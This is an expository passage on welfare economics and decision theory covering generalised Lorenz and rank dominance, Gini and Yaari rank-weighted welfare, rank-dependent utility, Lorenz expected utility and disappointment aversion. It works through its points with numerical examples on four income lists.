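The shortfall S(z) is also the area under the distribution function F up to z. Decision theorists say that x second-order stochastically dominates y when this area is nowhere larger for x, so their criterion is the same as comparing shortfalls. Josef Hadar and William Russell, and independently Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, showed in 1969 that x dominates y in this sense exactly when every increasing concave utility function gives x at least as much expected utility as y. Rothschild and Stiglitz's notion of risk is the special case in which the means are equal.

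For two normally distributed lotteries, dominance requires only a mean that is no lower and a variance that is no higher. In general, the variance is a poor guide. Suppose an investor ranks lotteries by subtracting one tenth of the variance from the mean. B's score is 7 − 1.3 = 5.7 and D's is 8 − 2.55 = 5.45, so she chooses B, although every risk-averse person who prefers more money to less finds D at least as good.

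Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend measures that avoid such conflicts. One is the average shortfall below the lottery's own mean, which is 1.5 for B and 2 for D. Subtracting it from the mean gives 5.5 for B and 6 for D, in line with dominance. This ranking never conflicts with dominance, because the subtraction gives the lottery's average when each outcome is capped at the mean. A dominating lottery has at least as high an average under any given cap, and its mean, which serves as its cap, is also at least as high.

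A dominated distribution can be turned into the one that dominates it by first adding income and then making progressive transfers. Suppose x and y have the same number of people and x's generalised curve is nowhere below y's. Giving the richest person in y the whole difference between the two totals makes the means equal and leaves every earlier partial sum unchanged. Progressive transfers can then turn the result into x, as the previous section showed. For example, B becomes D through the gift of 4 and the transfer of 1 described earlier, made in the opposite order.

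*Optimal Loss Allocation and Reflected Free Boundaries in Systemic Risk* (2026) proves the result for non-negative lotteries with finite means, including continuous ones. The proof matches each outcome of the better lottery with a group of outcomes from the worse one whose average is no higher, then tops up each group until the averages agree. Here D's 2 goes with B's 2, D's two 7s with B's 6 and 8, and D's 16 with B's 12. Only the 12 needs a top-up of 4, so the construction gives the same route.

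A dominated lottery has the same distribution as the dominating one plus a noise term whose average is zero or negative whatever the dominating lottery pays. Guan and colleagues found a weaker sufficient condition, which requires that, for each x, the noise average zero or less over all the cases in which the original lottery pays x or less. Suppose someone holding D loses 1 when it pays 2 and gains 1 when it pays 16. The older condition fails because the noise is positive at 16, but the new one holds because the averages up to 2, 7 and 16 are −1, −1/3 and 0. A risk whose losses come in bad times therefore makes a position worse for every risk-averse person, even if it returns some of the money in good times.

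### Beyond the average of utilities

As with equal means, the ranking does not require welfare to be a sum of utilities. Trannoy and Weymark note that it also holds for every welfare function that is increasing, symmetric, quasi-concave and unchanged when the population is copied.

Additivity starts to matter once a decision-maker has revealed a preference between two unranked distributions. Karsu, Morton and Argyris (2017), in *Capturing Preferences for Inequality Aversion in Decision Support*, give the example of someone who prefers (2, 7, 8) to (3, 4, 8). If she adds up utilities, the 8 cancels, and she must also prefer (2, 7, 1) to (3, 4, 1). If she instead takes the smaller income in each of the three possible pairs and adds the results, she values the first two lists at 11 and 10 but the other two at 4 and 5, so her preference reverses. Both methods respect generalised Lorenz dominance,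 but they support different inferences from her first preference.

A drawback of copying populations is that it makes welfare a matter of averages, regardless of how many people there are. If the entries measure well-being, two people at level 4 dominate four people at level 3. Trannoy and Weymark consider an alternative in which adding a person at some critical level of well-being makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If the critical level is 1, adding two such people to the smaller population gives (1, 1, 4, 4). Its partial sums are 1, 2, 6 and 10, against 3, 6, 9 and 12 for the four people at level 3, who now dominate. Using generalised Lorenz dominance to compare countries of different sizes therefore requires taking a position in population ethics.

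### A stricter test, rank by rank

We can avoid assuming that u is concave by comparing incomes at each rank. In *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, Saposnik (1981) says that x rank-dominates y if the poorest person in x has at least as much as the poorest in y, the second-poorest in x has at least as much as the second-poorest in y, and so on. Decision theorists call this first-order stochastic dominance. It holds exactly when the average of u is at least as high in x as in y for every increasing u, concave or not.

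A higher income at each rank gives a higher utility at each rank, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose the person at rank k has less in x than in y. Let u be 1 for incomes at or above y's kth income and 0 below it. At least n − k + 1 people in y reach that threshold, but at most n − k people in x do, so total utility is higher in y.

D does not rank-dominate B because its third-ranked person has 7 units instead of 8. Someone who judges by the number of people with at least 8 units prefers B, which has two such people to D's one. The generalised curve can still rank the pair because D's second-ranked person has one unit more, which offsets the loss at the next rank. Under generalised Lorenz dominance, gains to poorer people must cover a loss at any rank. A single quantile is therefore an unsafe measure for a risk-averse person. Value-at-risk, a standard measure in banking,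 is a quantile, and Ogryczak and Ruszczyński point out that it agrees with first-order dominance but can contradict second-order dominance.

Saposnik derived his test from a veil of ignorance, behind which people do not know their position in society. Someone who expects to be the worst off will compare only the lowest incomes, as in John Rawls's maximin principle. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to have any rank has a reason to favour a distribution with at least as high an income at every rank. The test again does not require welfare to be additive, since every welfare function that is symmetric and increasing in each income agrees with rank dominance.

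Rank dominance compares incomes by rank, not by person. In Saposnik's example, (5, 3) rank-dominates (2, 4) because its ordered incomes are 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4, even though the second person gets 3 instead of 4. If a change leaves every person at least as well off, the new distribution rank-dominates the old one, but rank dominance can also hold when some people lose.

### How many pairs of countries the tests can rank

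*Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions* (Bishop, Formby and Thistle, 1991) applied both tests to two international data sets. Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* reports that rank dominance ordered about 75 to 78 per cent of the pairs of countries, and generalised Lorenz dominance about 82 to 84 per cent. Japan's distribution dominated 16 others, but the criterion could not rank it against 9.

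These percentages show that differences in income level accounted for most of the rankings. Rank dominance gives no weight to equality, and allowing for inequality aversion raised the share of pairs that could be ranked by between four and nine percentage points. Large gaps between rich and poor countries make comparisons easy, since a country with several times another's average income will often have higher incomes at every rank.

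In *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty*, Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993) compared ten Western countries, which form 45 pairs, and used statistical tests to decide which pairs to count as ranked. First-order dominance ordered more than half of the pairs, and the generalised Lorenz curve ordered another 25 per cent, so the assumption of inequality aversion contributed much more in this group. When they truncated the distributions to study poverty, they could order up to 98 per cent of the pairs.

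### Gains that go only to the rich

Magdalou and Moyes, in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, say that generalised Lorenz dominance is widely accepted for comparing welfare between societies. Yet some changes that egalitarians may find repellent count as improvements under this criterion. If the richest person in B receives 988 more units, the distribution becomes (2, 6, 8, 1000). Its generalised Lorenz curve matches B's up to the third person and is higher at the end, so the new distribution dominates B.

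Bellù and Liberati reply that the criterion describes a decision-maker who wants higher incomes as well as more equal ones, and who therefore welcomes extra income that harms nobody. The criterion does not require anyone to value the gift highly. A person who places no value on income above 12 is indifferent to the gift. This is consistent with the criterion, which ranks the new distribution only as at least as good as the old one. It also does not let the rich gain at the expense of the poor. If the poorest person in B lost a single unit, no gift to the richest, however large, could produce dominance.

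Moore takes the objection further and argues that the criterion reflects a very weak preference for equity, because it never conflicts with a ranking that compares means first and uses an inequality measure such as the Gini coefficient only to break ties. That is true, but generalised Lorenz dominance also never conflicts with leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off, because the dominating list must have the higher income at the first rank where two lists of equal length differ. Agreement with a ranking that puts the mean first therefore cannot show that the criterion itself does so. The country comparisons are better evidence for Moore's view, though they show how the criterion behaved on particular data, not how strong an aversion to inequality it permits.

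Whether the objection still holds depends on why someone opposes the gift. She may fear that a person with 1,000 units will buy political influence or bid up the price of housing. Other people then lose something that the list of incomes leaves out, much as the poorest person lost from higher prices in the market example of Foster and colleagues. Measuring what people actually end up with would account for this loss. Alternatively, she may object to the gap itself, even if nobody else is worse off in any respect. She then rejects the assumption that welfare increases with each person's income, so the theorem does not apply to her view. But she must accept that destroying the richest person's extra income would be an improvement even though it benefits no one, which philosophers call levelling down.

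### Testing dominance with survey data

The comparisons so far assume that both distributions are known exactly, but in practice researchers estimate the curves from samples. The conjugate formula implies that the standard error of GL(p) estimated from a random sample of N people is approximately the standard deviation of max(Q(p) − X, 0), divided by √N. The quantile Q(p) also has to be estimated, but a small error in it hardly affects the estimate of GL(p), because Q(p) is the value of z that maximises pz − S(z).

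Suppose B and D describe the proportions in two large populations, and a researcher samples 400 people from each. At p = 0.4, the true curves are at 1.40 for B and 1.55 for D, with standard errors of about 0.087 and 0.108. The difference of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.139, so it could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 people from each population, the same difference would be more than five standard errors.

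Beach (2022), in *Better Off or More Apart?*, gives standard errors for the average incomes and income shares of groups such as tenths of the population, for use in testing rank, Lorenz and generalised Lorenz dominance. These standard errors do not require an assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, when incomes are non-negative, the formula for group averages overstates the error in the estimated mean of the poorest tenth. It gives this estimate a variance of 9ξ²/N, where ξ is the income at the top of that tenth. Adding the same amount to everyone's income would increase this figure, even though the estimate would not vary any more from sample to sample.

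Tests of this kind can separate changes in welfare from changes in inequality. Beach and Davidson (2025) set out procedures for testing both and illustrate them with Canadian census data from 2000 onward.

Even when one distribution truly dominates another, the estimated curves often cross in the tails. Everyone in the poorest quarter has 2 units in both B and D, so the true curves coincide there. In the samples, the share of people with 2 units will be slightly above or below a quarter. If it is larger in the sample from D, D's estimated curve starts to climb steeply at a later rank and falls below B's for a short stretch. With samples of equal size, this happens about half the time, however large they are. Misreported incomes at the bottom also distort the estimated curve, because they affect all the later sums. Some researchers therefore trim a small fraction of the sample at each end.

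Whether the sample curves cross therefore does not settle whether one distribution dominates the other. Statistical tests differ in which claim they assume at the start, called the null hypothesis. If the null is that D dominates B, a test rejects it when D's curve is significantly lower than B's at some rank. Failure to reject is weak evidence for dominance, since small samples seldom reveal significant differences. The same data may also fail to reject the null that B dominates D. Rejecting the null that D dominates B shows only that D does not dominate, and B may not dominate either.

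If the null is instead that D does not dominate B, rejecting it establishes dominance. Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed a test of this type in 1994. In the simplest version, the researcher divides the difference between the curves at each rank by its standard error, and rejects the null only if the smallest ratio is large enough. A single rank with an unclear difference is therefore enough to prevent rejection. All generalised Lorenz curves start at zero, and the lowest ranks contain few observations, so researchers usually have to leave out the tails. A large sample could establish that D's curve is higher than B's between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, but no sample could establish this for every rank, because the true curves coincide over the poorest quarter and touch again at p = 0.75.

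## Weighting outcomes by rank instead of transforming them

An expected-utility ranking transforms each income with u and then averages the results with equal weights. The opposite approach leaves incomes as they are and gives them unequal weights, with the largest weight on the lowest income. For n incomes in ascending order, it ranks distributions by

W(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0.

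The weights add up to 1, so W(x) is the equally distributed equivalent of x. Weymark (1981) studied rankings of this form in *Generalized gini inequality indices*. The name "generalized Gini" comes from the weights 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, which for four people give the mean multiplied by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient. With these weights, W is 4.625 for A = (1, 6, 8, 13), 5 for B = (2, 6, 8, 12), 4.75 for C = (3, 4, 7, 14) and 5.375 for D = (2, 7, 7, 16).

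Menahem Yaari arrived at the same formula from the theory of risk. He published it in 1987 as the "dual theory" of choice and applied it to incomes a year later.

To compare populations of different sizes, we can derive all the weights from one increasing function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. The worst-off fraction p of the population receives a total weight of g(p), so

wₖ = g(k/n) − g((k − 1)/n)

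W(X) = ∫₀¹ Q(t) dg(t).

The weights fall with rank when g is concave. The Gini weights use g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². Raising the exponent gives the single-parameter Ginis, which put more weight on the lowest outcomes.

Writers differ on whether to count probability from the worst outcome or the best, and a reader who confuses the two conventions will mistake risk aversion for risk seeking. Here g always applies to probability counted from the worst outcome. Yaari applied his function f to the probability of doing better than a given amount, so f(q) = 1 − g(1 − q). A concave g therefore corresponds to a convex f. For example, the Gini weights have f(q) = q².

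### Why falling weights lead back to the same curve

Let Sₖ be the combined income of the k poorest people. Each income is the difference between two neighbouring partial sums, xₖ = Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁. Substituting this into W and collecting terms, a step known as summation by parts, gives

W(x) = (w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Sₙ₋₁ + wₙSₙ.

None of the coefficients is negative, because the weights never rise and the last one is at least zero. If every partial sum is at least as large in x as in y, then W(x) ≥ W(y) for all such weights. To prove the converse, we can give each of the k lowest incomes a weight of 1/k and the rest a weight of zero. W is then the average income of the k poorest people, so if W(x) ≥ W(y) for every k, every partial sum is at least as large in x as in y. The heights of the generalised Lorenz curve are these partial sums divided by n, so all rankings with non-negative,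 non-increasing weights agree that x is at least as good as y exactly when x's generalised Lorenz curve is nowhere below y's.

B's partial sums exceed A's by 1, 1, 1 and 0. Its lead is

(w₁ − w₂) + (w₂ − w₃) + (w₃ − w₄) = w₁ − w₄,

which is never negative, and equals 0.375 for the Gini weights. C's partial sums differ from A's by 2, 0, −1 and 0, so its lead is 2(w₁ − w₂) − (w₃ − w₄), which can have either sign. The Gini weights fall in equal steps of 1/8 and favour C by 1/8. Equal weights on the lowest three incomes and none on the highest favour A by 1/3.

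When g is smooth, the continuous version is

W(X) = g′(1)μ + ∫₀¹ GL(p)·(−g″(p)) dp.

For the Gini weights, g′(1) = 0 and −g″ = 2, so W is twice the area under the generalised Lorenz curve.

The utility approach built every increasing concave u from caps on income. The rank-based approach uses averages over the worst-off instead, and the conjugate formulas in the previous section show why both approaches produce the same test.

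### Two independence conditions

Each theory rests on a condition about mixing. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y", and let F and Q be the distribution and quantile functions of the lotteries named in the subscripts. Expected utility requires that if X ≽ Y, then for every third lottery Z and every a between 0 and 1,

aF_X + (1 − a)F_Z ≽ aF_Y + (1 − a)F_Z.

Yaari's dual condition mixes the quantile functions instead:

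aQ_X + (1 − a)Q_Z ≽ aQ_Y + (1 − a)Q_Z.

In the first mixture, chance decides whether someone plays her own lottery or Z. In the second, she holds a fraction a of her own lottery and a fraction 1 − a of Z, and the two pay well or badly together. The social counterpart of the dual condition concerns sources of income. If one distribution of wages is better than another, it stays better after everyone receives a pension, provided each rank gets the same pension under both distributions and nobody changes rank. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*, a 2026 paper, instead derives the Gini formula from orderings of convex curves.

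The dual condition leads to the formula because any list is a sum of layers. Everyone in A has the first unit, the top three people have another 5, the top two another 2, and the richest person another 5. A layer of one unit that goes to the top fraction q is worth f(q). With the Gini weights, A is therefore worth

1 + 5 × 9/16 + 2 × 4/16 + 5 × 1/16 = 4.625.

According to Yaari's theorem, as stated by the Experimental Economics Center (2006), a preference over lotteries with prizes between 0 and 1 satisfies his five axioms exactly when it ranks the lotteries by the integral of f(G(t)), where G(t) is the probability of winning more than t.

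A person with Gini weights violates the expected-utility condition. She prefers C to A. Suppose that each lottery is played only if a fair coin lands heads, and that tails pays 10. The eight equally likely outcomes, from lowest to highest, have weights 15/64, 13/64 and so on down to 1/64. The version with A is worth 6.78 and the version with C 6.69, so she switches to A. The four 10s rank just below the top prize, which widens the gap between the weights on the two highest outcomes of the original lists, the place where C did worse than A.

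A person who values money by its square root breaks the dual condition. She also prefers C to A. Averaging each list with Z = (10, 10, 10, 100), rank by rank, turns A into (5.5, 8, 9, 56.5), with an average square root of 3.923, and C into (6.5, 7, 8.5, 57), with an average of 3.915, so she now prefers A. The lowest incomes in the two lists, 5.5 and 6.5, are now closer in value to her, so C's advantage at the bottom counts for less.

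Only the mean satisfies both conditions, if g is continuous and strictly increasing. To see why, take a lottery that pays 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. By the dual theory, it is worth a certain 1 − g(p). Suppose someone plays it with probability q and otherwise receives 1. Overall she gets 0 with probability pq, so her position is worth 1 − g(pq). Expected-utility independence lets us replace the inner lottery with its certain value, which makes the position worth 1 − g(p)g(q). Hence

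g(pq) = g(p)g(q).

Repeating the argument with 0 as the alternative prize gives f(pq) = f(p)f(q). The two equations imply that g and f are power functions, so pˢ = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ for some r and s. For small p the right-hand side is close to rp, so s = 1 and then r = 1. The Gini weights satisfy the equation for f but not the one for g, since g(1/4) is 7/16 and g(1/2)² is 9/16.

The dual theory lets someone dislike risk even though every extra pound is worth the same to her. Expected utility cannot separate her attitude to risk from her attitude to extra money, because the curvature of u represents both. But the dual theory can also imply all-or-nothing investment, whereas most people diversify. Suppose an investor with Gini weights can divide her money between a safe asset and a fund whose returns follow B. Every portfolio is a quantile mixture of B and a sure amount, so its value changes at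 a constant rate as she moves money from one to the other. She therefore puts everything into the fund if the safe return is 4.9, and nothing if it is 5.1.

With rank weights, the social value of giving a poor person one more unit of income depends only on how many people are poorer than she is, whereas under a sum of utilities it depends only on her income.

A government using rank weights still has to choose them. In *A controversial proposal concerning inequality measurement* (1988), Yaari gave axioms for linear inequality measures and a measure of a policy maker's "equality mindedness". He also tried to infer the policy maker's preferences from the tax system by assuming that taxes impose an equal sacrifice on everyone. If a person's sacrifice is her tax multiplied by her weight, weights must be inversely proportional to taxes. Four people who pay 1, 2, 4 and 8 would then have weights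 of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Yaari acknowledged that the equal-sacrifice assumption is the controversial step. Taxes also reflect lobbying, the cost of collection and worries about incentives, none of which shows how much a government cares about equality.

### No utility function reproduces the Gini ranking

The two approaches agree about which pairs everyone ranks the same way, but an individual ranking from one approach generally has no equivalent in the other. In the classic example, *A theorem on the measurement of inequality* (Newbery, 1970) shows that no sum of utilities ranks distributions with the same mean in the same order as the Gini coefficient.

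A pair of transfers is enough to see why. In A, move one unit from the person with 6 to the poorest person, and one unit from the person with 8 to the richest. The result is (2, 5, 7, 14). With Gini weights, the first transfer gains 7/16 − 5/16 and the second loses 3/16 − 1/16, so the Gini coefficient stays the same. A sum of utilities that agreed with it would have to satisfy

u(1) + u(6) + u(8) + u(13) = u(2) + u(5) + u(7) + u(14).

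The same transfers would also cancel out if the richest person started with 23 instead of 13:

u(1) + u(6) + u(8) + u(23) = u(2) + u(5) + u(7) + u(24).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives u(14) − u(13) = u(24) − u(23). The top income was arbitrary, and the argument also works with smaller transfers and lower incomes. Equal additions to income must therefore raise u by the same amount at every income level, which makes u a straight line. But a straight-line u makes A and B equally good, even though their Gini coefficients differ (0.339 for A and 0.286 for B).

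The result assumes that each person's utility depends only on her own income. *Social welfare and the Gini coefficient revisited* (1985) extends Newbery's negative theorem, then reverses it by letting utility also depend on a person's position in the distribution. One way is to make utility equal to a person's income minus her deprivation. Her deprivation is the sum of the amounts by which richer people's incomes exceed hers, divided by the size of the population. In A the deprivations are 6, 2.25, 1.25 and 0, which average 2.375. Average income minus average deprivation is 4.625, the same as with the Gini weights.

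A defender of the Gini coefficient can therefore still treat social welfare as the sum of individuals' well-being, if she accepts that having richer neighbours makes people worse off. Someone who regards this effect as envy, and thinks policy should ignore it, needs another justification for the rank weights.

### Weights that reject some progressive transfers

One can also use rank weights to express doubts about the principle of transfers. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition*, start from the observation that a progressive transfer narrows one gap but may widen others. If the person with 8 in B gives one unit to the person with 6, the result is (2, 7, 7, 12). The two people in the middle are now equal, but the gaps separating them from the poorest and the richest have each grown from 4 to 5. The transfer that turns A into B does not raise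 this problem, because it widens no gap.

Suppose we ask only that welfare never fall when the mean stays the same and no gap widens. Rewriting W in terms of the gaps between neighbours gives

W(x) = μ − Σₖ (g(k/n) − k/n)(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ).

W meets the requirement whenever g(p) is at least p at every rank. This condition is weaker than concavity. For example, the weights 0.40, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15 satisfy it because they add up to at least 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 over the first one, two and three people, but g is not concave because the third weight is larger than the second. With these weights, W is 0.25 higher for B than for A, and the transfer between the two middle people in B lowers W from 5.80 to 5.75.

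Chateauneuf and Moyes also consider a ranking that counts a change as an improvement when nobody's deprivation increases. Welfare is consistent with this ranking if the average weight on the people above rank p never rises as p rises. In the example these averages are 0.25 for everyone, 0.20 for the top three, 0.20 for the top two and 0.15 for the richest, so the weights meet this condition too. A third ranking uses the gaps between each person and those poorer than her, and the corresponding condition applies to the average weights of the people below each rank.

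We cannot make any of these distinctions with a sum of utilities. In a population of two there is only one gap, so every progressive transfer narrows all the gaps. If these transfers count as improvements, u must be concave, and then every progressive transfer in every larger population also counts as an improvement. We learn much less about a rank-weighted ranking from two-person comparisons, because they fix only the value of g at one half.

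Whether this flexibility is an advantage depends on why someone cares about inequality. Someone who cares because a unit of income does more good for a poorer person has no reason to object to the transfer between the middle two people. A concern with social distance gives more reason to object, because the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the next person up, although it also brings her closer to the third.

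### Combining utility with rank weights

John Quiggin combined the two approaches in 1982. His rank-dependent utility first applies u to the outcomes and then weights the results by rank:

V(X) = ∫₀¹ u(Q(t)) dg(t).

This reduces to expected utility when g(p) = p, and to Yaari's theory when u is a straight line. With the square root as u and the Gini weights, A has a value of 1.96 and B has a value of 2.13.

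Earlier attempts to weight probabilities transformed the probability of each outcome separately, and could predict that people would choose a lottery certain to pay less than the alternative. Suppose a person replaces each probability with its square root. A certain 10 is worth 10 to her, but an even chance of 9.8 or 9.9 is worth 0.707 × 19.7, or about 13.9. Quiggin's method avoids this by transforming the cumulative probability, so that the weights always add up to 1.

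Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, distinguish the theories by how they treat outcomes that two lotteries share. Under expected utility, we can replace a shared outcome with any other without changing the preference between the lotteries. Under their condition of rank separability, we can do so only if the replacement leaves the rank order intact. In the coin-toss example, if tails pays 12 instead of 10, the Gini-weighted person still prefers the version with A. If it pays 20, the shared outcome moves above the top prizes of both lists, and she returns to C.

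Chew, Karni and Safra showed in 1987 that such a person avoids every mean-preserving spread exactly when u and g are both concave, with g applied to probability counted from the worst outcome. Chew and Epstein obtain the same condition as a special case of a more general theorem.

The two conditions are sufficient because a mean-preserving spread lowers the generalised Lorenz curve of utilities when u is concave, and non-increasing weights never give a lower curve a higher value. The function g has to be concave because some spreads are so small that u is nearly straight over the outcomes involved. Whether the person accepts such a spread depends only on the weights, and if they rose anywhere, she would accept one there. The function u has to be concave because a spread can affect just two tiny slices of probability on either side of the same rank. The weights on these slices are almost equal,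 so whether she accepts the spread depends only on u.

A strongly concave g therefore cannot make up for a convex u. Take someone with the Gini weights and u(x) = x². She never prefers a lottery to its mean for certain, because

μ² = (1/n²)(Σₖ xₖ² + 2Σⱼ﹤ₖ xⱼxₖ) ≥ (1/n²)Σₖ (1 + 2(n − k))xₖ²,

and the right-hand side is her value for the lottery. The inequality holds because, with incomes in ascending order, xⱼxₖ is at least xⱼ² whenever j is below k. Yet she accepts some mean-preserving spreads. Suppose a lottery has 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 49 are 0, two are 5 and 49 are 10. Changing the two 5s into a 0 and a 10 multiplies their contribution to her value by 9,900/5,000, or nearly two. Under expected utility, preferring the mean to every lottery is equivalent to avoiding every spread. Under rank-dependent utility, it is a weaker requirement.

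### Lorenz expected utility

Rank-dependent utility is itself a special case of a theory that brings the Lorenz curve back explicitly. Gul and Pesendorfer (2023), in *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, asked what all preferences over lotteries with a single cardinal utility scale have in common. A scale u is cardinal in their sense if a preference between two lotteries survives whenever we multiply all the utilities in both by the same positive number or add the same constant to them. They found that every such preference has the form

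U(X) = δ(Lᵤ) × E[u(X)],

where E[u(X)] is expected utility, Lᵤ is the Lorenz curve of the lottery's utilities, and δ is a discount that depends only on that curve. The scale assigns 0 to the worst possible outcome and 1 to the best.

The formula generalises a welfare function that Eytan Sheshinski proposed in 1972, mean income multiplied by 1 − G. Sheshinski's function corresponds to a straight-line u and a discount of 1 − G. To see what a curved u adds, take the square root, with 0 as the worst possible outcome. The scale's upper end does not affect the comparison, so we can leave the square roots as they are. The utilities in A are 1, 2.449, 2.828 and 3.606. Their mean is 2.471 and their Gini coefficient is 0.207, so

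U(A) = (1 − 0.207) × 2.471 = 1.96.

This is the value rank-dependent utility gave. A certain payment of 3.84 would be equally good. That payment would be 6.11 if the person applied only the square root, and 4.625 if she applied only the Gini discount.

**The axiom.** Gul and Pesendorfer's central assumption is a weaker version of independence that involves mixing with a certain amount x. Instead of tossing one coin for the whole lottery, they adjust the prizes one at a time. Each prize y above x becomes the certain amount that is as good as getting y with probability a and x otherwise. Each prize below x gets the same treatment with a probability b in place of a. The axiom requires that for each a there be some b for which this operation preserves all preferences, whatever the lotteries and whatever x:

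if F ≽ G, then F_ab x ≽ G_ab x,

where F_ab x is the adjusted version of F.

Using two probabilities allows for a person who treats good and bad prizes differently. With Gini weights and a straight-line u, an even chance of 7 or a higher prize is worth 7 plus a quarter of the gap between them. For a prize below 7, a probability of about 0.134 is enough to bring the value down from 7 by a quarter of the gap. If x = 7, the adjusted lists are (5.5, 6.75, 7.25, 8.5) for A and (6, 6.25, 7, 8.75) for C. Each outcome is a quarter of its original distance from 7, and C is still ahead, by 6.44 to 6.41. An expected-utility maximiser can always use the same probability for both kinds of prize (b = a).

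This axiom, together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for higher payoffs, is equivalent to the existence of a cardinal scale and to the formula. The preference relation also determines u and δ uniquely.

**The discount.** Besides being continuous, δ has to satisfy two conditions. Let ι be the diagonal, the Lorenz curve of a certain outcome. The mixture condition is

δ(aL + (1 − a)ι) = aδ(L) + 1 − a.

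Adding the same constant to every utility moves the Lorenz curve towards the diagonal, and this condition makes U rise by that constant. Setting a = 0 shows that an outcome that is certain has a discount of 1, which leaves its value unchanged.

The derivative condition says that for two different curves L and M and any a from 0 up to but not including 1,

δ(L) > aδ(M) whenever L′(p) ≥ aM′(p) at every rank p.

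The utility at any rank is the slope of the Lorenz curve there multiplied by the mean. If one lottery gives at least as much utility as another at every rank, the condition applies with *a* equal to the lower mean divided by the higher, and it ensures that the better lottery has the higher U. Without the condition, the discount for inequality could outweigh a gain that leaves nobody worse off.

One of Gul and Pesendorfer's examples fails the mixture condition as written. The function is b + (1 − b)(1 − L⁻¹(p)), where b is between 0 and 1 and L⁻¹(p) is the share of the population that together holds a fraction p of total utility. When the outcome is certain, this equals 1 − (1 − b)p, which is less than 1, so the function cannot serve as δ. It may still be a reasonable way to describe inequality.

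A person with a Lorenz expected utility is risk averse, meaning they avoid every mean-preserving spread, if u is concave and δ never falls when the Lorenz curve rises. A spread in money lowers the generalised Lorenz curve of utilities. We can restore the original distribution by adding utility and making progressive transfers of it, and neither step lowers U. Conversely, if u is concave and the person avoids every spread, δ cannot fall when the Lorenz curve rises. Gul and Pesendorfer prove this by shrinking lotteries towards the worst outcome. Near that outcome u is almost straight, so the Lorenz curve of utilities approaches the Lorenz curve of money measured above the worst outcome.

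They could not show that a risk-averse person must have a concave u. This is known for rank-dependent utility and for disappointment aversion (described below), but they left the general case open. Their result therefore gives a reliable way to construct risk-averse preferences, but it doesn't rule out others that combine a partly convex u with some unusual discount.

The discount governs attitudes to small risks. Suppose a person with 100 faces an even chance of gaining or losing 1. With the square root as u and no discount, she would pay about 0.0025 to avoid the gamble. If the stake were 0.1, she would pay about 0.000025, a hundredth as much for a tenth of the stake. With the Gini discount and a linear u, she would pay half the stake in each case, 0.5 and then 0.05. Economists call this first-order risk aversion. Pesendorfer lists a January 2026 version of the paper under the title *Lorenz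 Expected Utility and First Order Risk Aversion*.

### Special cases of the discount

If δ is always 1, the theory reduces to expected utility. If δ is linear, meaning that the discount for an average of two Lorenz curves is the average of their discounts, the theory becomes rank-dependent utility. The Gini discount is linear because it is twice the area under the curve.

A more cautious person might consider several weighting functions and judge each lottery by the one that gives it the lowest value. Gul and Pesendorfer call this maxmin nonexpected utility. It requires a hedging axiom: if F is at least as good as G, then a rank-by-rank preference mixture of the two is at least as good as G. Rank-dependent utility is the case with only one weighting function.

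Disappointment aversion, which Gul introduced in 1991, also belongs to this family. A person compares each outcome with the value of the lottery as a whole, and gives outcomes below that value an extra weight of β. Her value z solves

(1 + β) × average shortfall below z = average excess above z,

with shortfalls and excesses measured in utility. For A, with β = 1 and a straight-line u, the solution is 5.8, since twice the shortfall of 4.8 equals the sum of the excesses, 0.2, 2.2 and 7.2. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025) connect this theory with asymmetric least squares, a method from econometrics. The number 5.8 minimises the sum of squared deviations from the outcomes in A when deviations below it count double.

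The equation has z on both sides, but Gul and Pesendorfer's discount gives the answer directly:

δ(L) = min over p of (1 + βL(p))/(1 + βp).

This person counts the worst fraction p of outcomes 1 + β times and divides by the total weight, which multiplies the mean by a ratio that depends on p. The person chooses the p that makes the result lowest. For A, which has a mean of 7, the lowest ratio is 0.829, at p = 1/4, so A is again worth 5.8. B is worth 6 and C about 5.83, so this person prefers C to A, as the person with Gini weights does.

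Disappointment aversion satisfies betweenness, the principle that someone who finds two lotteries equally good will find a coin toss between them just as good. Rank-dependent utility can violate it. With the Gini weights, for example, A and (2, 5, 7, 14) both have a value of 4.625, but a coin toss between them has a value of only 4.56. Chew and Epstein point out that expected utility is the only theory that belongs to both the betweenness and rank-based families. Adding betweenness to Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms leaves a model that they attribute to Klaus Nehring, which has one parameter for pessimism and another for sensitivity to unlikely extremes. Adding the hedging axiom as well leaves only disappointment aversion.

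In *Rank Dependent Disappointment Aversion*, Pesendorfer combines rank-dependent utility and disappointment aversion in a model with one utility function, one weighting function and one disappointment parameter, β. The model reduces to rank-dependent utility when β is zero and to disappointment aversion when probabilities are not transformed.

### Choices that change when both prizes become less likely

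One motive for leaving expected utility is a pattern of choice associated with the economist Maurice Allais. Gul and Pesendorfer illustrate it with four lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Other prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 40 or 80, with probability 1/2 each |
| 2 | 10% | 50 or 100, with probability 45% each |
| 3 | 1/3 | 40 or 80, with probability 1/3 each |
| 4 | 40% | 50 or 100, with probability 30% each |

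Lottery 3 gives a two-thirds chance of playing lottery 1, and lottery 4 gives a two-thirds chance of playing lottery 2. Both otherwise give nothing. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 must therefore prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4. But many people would find it natural to choose the safer lottery in the first pair and the riskier one in the second.

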